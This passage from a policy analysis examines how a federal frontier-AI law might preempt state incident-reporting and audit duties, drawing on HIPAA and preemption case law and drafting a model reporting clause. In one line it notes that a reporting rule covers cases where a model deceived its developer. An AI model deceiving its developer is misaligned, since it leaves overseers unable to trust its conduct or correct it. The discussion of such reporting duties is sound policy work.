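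A court that compares whole laws must decide which one is stricter overall. If a developer had ten incidents in a year and only one injured anybody, the federal law would require ten reports and State A's law would require one. A judge who counted reports would call the federal law stricter and displace State A's. Without State A's faster report, the first government report on the incident that injured someone could arrive up to 12 days later. A judge who cared more about speed in serious cases would call State A's law stricter.

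Comparing provisions is the better method for incident reports because it preserves the faster deadline and still covers near misses, but it would not settle every case. Suppose a state requires a short public notice of an incident, while the federal government requires a long confidential report. Which rule is stricter depends on whether the reports are supposed to help the public or officials.

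HIPAA largely avoids that problem because its definition of "more stringent" is based on how well a state law protects patients' privacy and access to their own records. An AI reporting law has several purposes that can conflict, including warning officials, informing the public and keeping security details secret. Congress would have to say which purpose determines strictness for each duty.

A federal law could also avoid many comparisons by displacing only the state laws that conflict with it, as HIPAA does. A developer can report the theft to State A on day 3 and to the federal government by day 15, so both duties would stand and courts would not need to decide which was stricter. However, developers would have to file more duplicate reports.

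### Who would decide?

Judges would decide whether a state duty is stricter than the federal ceiling allows, unless Congress gave that decision to someone else. They would usually do so after a dispute had begun. A state attorney general could sue a developer that failed to report, and the developer could argue that federal law displaced the duty. That defense does not normally let a company move the case to federal court, so a state judge might rule first. A developer could instead sue in federal court before the state acted and ask for an order blocking enforcement.

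Those routes could lead to different answers. California, New York and Illinois are in different federal appeals circuits (the Ninth, Second and Seventh), and a decision in one does not bind the others. The Supreme Court could settle a disagreement, but it might not take a case for years. Until then, a cautious developer would probably follow the strictest plausible reading, because a report usually costs much less than a $1 million penalty.

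Congress could get earlier answers by letting a federal agency decide whether federal law preempts a state duty. Under the federal law on transporting hazardous materials, a company affected by a state rule can ask the Department of Transportation for such a decision, and the losing side can then go to court. A similar process for AI would give developers an answer before they risked a penalty. States might distrust it, however, because a presidential administration that opposed their laws could influence the decision.

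The June draft's sponsors and the July bill's text both leave open how much authority such a ruling would carry. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to an agency merely because the wording is ambiguous. Congress can still give an agency some discretion, but only in the statute. The July bill lets the Commerce Department write rules on frameworks, verifiers and reporting procedures, but section 9 gives it no role in deciding which state laws remain in force.

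### Can a stricter state duty still fall?

A floor would not protect every stricter state duty. Even if the statute had a savings clause, a court could find that federal law impliedly preempted a state duty that obstructed a federal objective.

That happened in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). Alexis Geier was injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree in Washington, D.C. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and Geier sued under local law, arguing that Honda should have installed one. Federal rules had required automakers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of that year's cars, with the share due to rise over time. Under the federal statute, complying with a federal safety standard did not exempt a company from liability under common law, which judges make through their decisions.

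The Supreme Court ruled for Honda, 5 to 4. The majority agreed that the statute's express preemption clause did not bar Geier's suit, but it held that the ordinary rules of conflict preemption still applied despite the savings clause. The Transportation Department had deliberately sought a mix of safety devices, introduced gradually, and a local duty to install airbags in every car would have interfered with that plan.

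*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) had the opposite outcome. Diana Levine, of Vermont, lost part of her arm after a clinician injected an antinausea drug that entered an artery. A jury found that Wyeth, the manufacturer, should have given a stronger warning about that method of injection. Wyeth argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its label and that state law could not require a different one.

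The Court ruled for Levine by 6 votes to 3. FDA rules let Wyeth strengthen the warning without waiting for approval, and Wyeth had not shown that the agency would have rejected the change. The company could therefore obey both federal and state law. The Court also found that Congress had not meant FDA approval to prevent states from demanding more. It gave no weight to a recent FDA statement to the contrary, because the agency had reversed its earlier position without first letting the public comment.

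For AI reports, whether a court followed *Wyeth* or *Geier* would depend on why the federal government chose its rule. A developer can meet a shorter state deadline by reporting early, much as the drugmaker Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its label. To win under *Geier*, the developer would have to show that Congress deliberately chose the longer period, and the federal deadline alone would not prove that.

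*Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011) makes the developer's task harder. Federal rules let automakers choose between two kinds of seat belt for certain rear seats, and the Supreme Court allowed a state-law suit claiming that Mazda should have installed the safer kind. The Court found that the regulator had left the choice open mainly because of cost, and that keeping it open was not a significant federal objective. It reasoned that if a judgment about cost were enough to displace state law, almost any federal minimum could become a maximum. A developer would therefore need more than evidence that Congress considered a 72-hour deadline expensive.

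State rules that force developers to publish security details would be easier to challenge. Under the July U.S. House text, Commerce must restrict access to incident reports to staff who need them. A developer could also delay publishing its transparency report on a model deployed confidentially for national security reasons, as long as it sent the report to Commerce. If the bill became a floor and a state required developers to publish both kinds of report immediately, the state rule would be stricter about transparency but would defeat the federal protection for secrecy. That conflict resembles *Geier* much more than a difference in deadlines does.

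Congress could reduce the uncertainty by stating in the statute that states may set shorter deadlines but may not publish confidential incident reports. A court would then have little reason to find that a shorter deadline obstructed Congress's purpose.

Developers may also find the Supreme Court less receptive to arguments about federal purposes than it was in 2000. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in *Wyeth* but wrote that judges should not strike down state laws for obstructing broad federal aims that the statute does not express. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court upheld state identity-theft prosecutions of noncitizens who had used other people's Social Security numbers to get jobs. The majority said that a possible conflict with federal enforcement priorities was not enough for preemption, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal law, not to the preferences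 of federal officials.

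## Can one statute combine a ceiling and a floor?

One statute can set a ceiling for some state requirements and a floor for others. HIPAA made billing formats uniform but let states protect privacy more strictly. For frontier AI, Congress could set one deadline for incident reports and leave audits to the states, or displace state duties only after the federal ones take effect. The designs below come from the bills, the state laws, and their critics.

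### Displacing only the duties that Congress replaces

One-for-one displacement means federal law would override a state duty only if it imposed a matching one. Bullock, who calls this "one-to-one preemption", wants Congress to proceed issue by issue, partly because a bill with strong frontier safety duties and no child safety duties would give child safety advocates nothing in return for the state laws they would lose. He predicted that if the June draft clearly worked one-for-one, most AI safety advocates and several other groups of opponents would support it or become neutral.

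The July FRONTIER Act came closer to this design, and *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes section 9 that way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* similarly describes the federal rules as taking precedence over new state laws in areas the bill regulates.

But section 9 blocks state rules based on their subject, even when the FRONTIER Act imposes no equivalent duty. Suppose Illinois required developers to tell the state before they started a very large training run, as the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have done at the federal level. The Act contains no such duty, but section 9 would probably block the Illinois rule because the section covers disclosures about a model's training that relate to monitoring catastrophic risk. A clause that blocked only state duties equivalent to those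 in the Act would let Illinois go ahead.

Under such a clause, federal law could override a state duty only if the developer owes the federal government the same kind of report, document or audit for the same model or event. A company that spent too little on AI to owe a federal framework would still owe one to California. Stan reported that Senator Cruz said his talks with Klobuchar and Thune concerned biological or nuclear threats. Under the same test, a bill covering only those threats would leave in place the duties states impose on developers concerning cyberattacks and loss of control.

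Developers would get less uniformity than under section 9, since states could add any duty that Congress had not thought of. Developers would also dispute which state duties match federal ones. For example, a developer might argue that notice of a training run is just an early version of the transparency report it must publish at release.

States would have a different problem, because one-for-one displacement does not require the federal duty to be as strict as the state duty it replaces. The June draft's 15-day deadline would have displaced New York's 72-hour deadline under this design too. States would therefore have reason to insist on a minimum federal standard before accepting it.

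### One form, one recipient and one deadline

Congress could instead fix how, where and when developers report an incident, while letting states ask for more information. Nobody appears to have proposed this for frontier AI, but the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has some of the necessary parts. It would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set formats and procedures for federal reports and require more information in them, but it would not let states add questions.

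Suppose thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals in several states. The developer would file one report through a federal website. California might also ask how many of its residents the attack had harmed, and New York might ask which hospitals had lost service. The developer would answer on the same site, and Commerce would pass the answers to the states. This arrangement would remove most of the duplication in incident reporting, where one theft could otherwise require five filings.

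The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 made a similar division for some investments. States can no longer require mutual funds to register separately with them, but they can still require copies of what the funds file with the federal securities regulator, charge fees and prosecute fraud. The act leaves states less power than this design would, because they can demand little information that the federal regulator has not already collected.

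The main risk for developers is that answering the extra questions could take as much work as filing separate reports. If twenty states each wrote a questionnaire, engineers would have to answer all of them while still trying to contain the theft. A later deadline for the state questions would help, and so would a rule limiting those questions to facts about the incident.

States would give up the power to demand faster reports and would depend on Commerce to forward the reports it received. If a federal official held a report for a week, every state would learn of the theft a week late, whereas a state that requires its own reports hears directly from the company.

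### Treating a federal report as state compliance

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted versions of another design, which lets a developer satisfy state law by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. Congress has not passed a reporting statute, so nobody has applied these provisions to one.

The July bill's reporting rule would probably qualify in all three states, since its deadline and its definition of an incident are at least as strict as theirs. The June draft would have been less likely to qualify. Even California, which has the same 15-day deadline, might have refused to designate it because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft did not require reports when a model deceived its developer.

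The audits would determine whether Illinois could accept the July bill in place of its whole act. The bill's compliance audit uses much of Illinois's wording but checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, while Illinois's audit also covers transparency reports and other publications. Illinois officials could reasonably decide either way.

This design lets developers send fewer reports while states keep their power to enforce. If a developer chose the federal standard and then missed its deadline, Illinois could sue under its own act. Illinois would not have to opt in to the federal system or pause its case if the US Attorney General also sued. The developer could face both federal and state penalties for one late report.

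The weakness for developers is that each state decides for itself, and the provisions do not require agencies to decide promptly. A company might have to keep filing in New York for a year after California accepted the federal report. More states could also pass frontier laws without such a provision.

Congress could end that uncertainty by providing that a timely federal report satisfies every state duty to report the same incident. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states to pass or keep particular laws, and that a preemption clause must regulate private parties. The clause should therefore give developers a right to comply through a federal report rather than order state agencies to accept the report, which would be easier to challenge.

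### Waiting until the federal system works

If courts read section 9 of the July bill as covering existing state laws, some state duties would end long before federal ones replaced them. The table shows the schedule for a company that already qualifies as a developer in the relevant tier.

| Part of the July bill | When it would start |
|---|---|
| Limits on state law | Day of enactment |
| Transparency reports; 24-hour reports to police about imminent danger | Day of enactment |
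| Federal channel for 72-hour incident reports | Within 180 days |
| Rules on the content of frameworks and on licensing verifiers | Within 180 days |
| First frameworks and compliance audits | Within one year |
| Verification of very large developers | Within one year of the first suitable verifier's license, which has no deadline |

Verification would probably start last. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, Commerce would have until December 28 to write its licensing rules. If it then licensed the first verifier able to take on a client on July 1, 2028, a very large developer would have until July 1, 2029 to hire one. The verifier would have up to six months to submit its first report, which might not arrive until January 2030, two and a half years after enactment.

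The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, shared Americans for Responsible Innovation's concern about this delay. In a statement that Lori Trahan's office collected, AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress not to preempt state laws "until their federal replacements are ready".

Commerce could easily miss its deadlines. The bill requires it to publish proposed rules and consider comments before making them final, and federal officials have still not settled the definition of a reportable cyber incident under a law passed in 2022. Commerce may also lack the money. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), CAISI was receiving $15 million a year, compared with the $100 million in the June draft. The July bill gives the work to a new Under Secretary but authorizes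 no similar sum, and its only fees are for running the register of large developers.

Congress could solve the timing problem by having each limit on state law take effect only when the federal duty that replaces it does. California's incident rule would yield once the federal channel opened, and Illinois's audit once the federal audits began. The bill already takes this approach with developers, who do not have to hire a verifier until Commerce has licensed one with room for new clients, but it does not give states the same protection.

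This change would also give developers a reason to want the federal rules finished. Under section 9 as written, a developer may benefit from delay because it could be free of state duties while the federal ones are pending. With a linked start date, it would have to follow state law until Commerce was ready.

But a start date can encourage officials to produce a weak rule quickly. An administration that wanted to end state regulation could issue a short rule, open a website and declare the system ready. Congress could guard against this by listing what the rule must contain and, for audits, requiring a minimum number of licensed verifiers. The July bill already requires GAO, Congress's audit agency, to report each year on how many licensed verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand, which would give Congress some evidence for setting the minimum.

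### Ending the ceiling after a few years

The June draft would have limited state power for three years, while the July bill would do so permanently. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this meant "permanently tying the hands of states". An expiration date lets developers plan around one set of rules for a known period and makes Congress decide whether to renew the limit.

Three years would be too short if the period began at enactment. In the example above, the first verification report arrived in January 2030 and a three-year ceiling would expire that July, leaving Congress six months of evidence on the most demanding part of the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would have started audits sooner, within a year of enactment. That would still have left only about two years of results. It would make more sense to start the three years when the federal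 duties begin.

Congress would also have to decide which provisions expire. The June draft would have ended CAISI's authorities along with the ceiling, so a failure to renew the law could have left the country with state rules and no working federal system. If only the ceiling expired, developers would still have to meet the federal duties, which would serve as a floor that states could build on.

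Past sunset clauses support Bullock's worry that a temporary ceiling could last indefinitely. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. In 1996 Congress barred states from regulating several credit reporting subjects until 2004, and in December 2003 it made that limit permanent. In both cases, the businesses that benefited had an interest in defending the limit when it came up for renewal, as AI developers would.

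The credit reporting law also offers a more encouraging example. Its ceiling was due to expire, which gave both sides a reason to bargain. When Congress made the ceiling permanent, it also gave consumers new federal rights, including a free annual credit report. A sunset on AI preemption could have the same effect, but states would have little leverage if everyone expected renewal.

Making a ceiling expire sooner also does not make up for weak federal duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, negotiators cut the House's 2025 moratorium from ten years to five. The Senate still removed it almost unanimously.

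### A clause for incident reports

A statute could combine a single reporting system, recognition of federal reports and a linked start date in a clause like this:

1. The Commerce Department shall run one electronic channel for reports of critical safety incidents. A developer shall report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Commerce shall send a copy within 24 hours to each state that requires a report and will keep it confidential.
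2. A state may require further facts about the incident. The developer shall supply them through the federal channel within 10 days of its first report.
3. A developer that meets these deadlines satisfies every state duty to report that incident. If it misses one, a state may enforce its own reporting law.
4. Paragraph 3 applies only to incidents that a developer discovers at least 30 days after Commerce has issued a final reporting rule and opened the channel. It does not apply while the rule is not in force or the channel is closed.
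5. Nothing here limits other state duties, including audits and emergency reports to police.

Suppose the clause became law on July 1, 2027, with a federal rule due by December 28. If Commerce issued the rule and opened the channel late, on June 1, 2028, paragraph 3 would apply from July 1, 2028.

On February 1, 2028, before the rule is ready, a developer learns that thieves have used its stolen model in an attack that injured a patient. The state laws still apply, so the developer must report to New York and Illinois by February 4 and to California by February 16. If section 9 of the July bill applied to existing state laws, the developer would not have to file any of those reports. It would not have to file the federal 72-hour report either, because the channel for sending it would not exist. It would have to tell the police only if the danger was still imminent.

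If the developer discovered the same attack on August 1, 2028, it would report to Commerce by August 4. Commerce would send copies to the three states within a day, and the developer would answer any state questions by August 14. If a court later struck down the federal rule, the state reporting duties would apply again to new incidents, so the states would not be left without a reporting rule.

Suppose State A passes a stricter law in 2029, after the federal system is running. The law requires every report within 24 hours, including the names of any affected hospitals. It also requires reports from developers whose models fall below the federal computing threshold, and a yearly audit by a state-licensed auditor. The table compares the July bill, the clause above and a simple floor that preserves every stricter state duty.

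| State A's requirement | July bill | Combined clause | Simple floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report within 24 hours | Displaced | A timely 72-hour federal report is enough | Survives |
| Names of affected hospitals | Displaced | Survives, with 10 days to answer | Survives |
| Reports on smaller models | Displaced | Survives | Survives |
| Yearly state audit | Displaced | Survives | Survives |

Under the combined clause, State A could learn of an incident up to three days later than it wanted, because the developer would have 72 hours to report and Commerce another 24 to send the copy. The delay could matter if hospitals in the state needed to disconnect their systems before the next attack. The emergency duty to tell the police within 24 hours would still apply when lives were in immediate danger, but it would not cover every theft. Congress could let Commerce shorten the federal deadline,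 which would speed up reports everywhere without creating different state deadlines.

Developers would object more strongly to the last row, because the clause makes a cheap duty uniform but doesn't cover audits, the most expensive duty. Congress could extend the same approach to audits by letting one federal audit satisfy state audit laws where it covers the same questions, but it should wait until enough qualified auditors are available. State A could still require its own auditor to examine anything the federal audit left out.

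The clause would also need a rule for incidents that develop over time. If thieves stole a model in March and used it to attack a hospital in April, the developer might argue that its March report satisfied the state duty for both events. The July bill's channel would let developers amend their reports "as necessary" but sets no deadline. Requiring an update within 72 hours of learning about a new injury would make the developer report the attack too.
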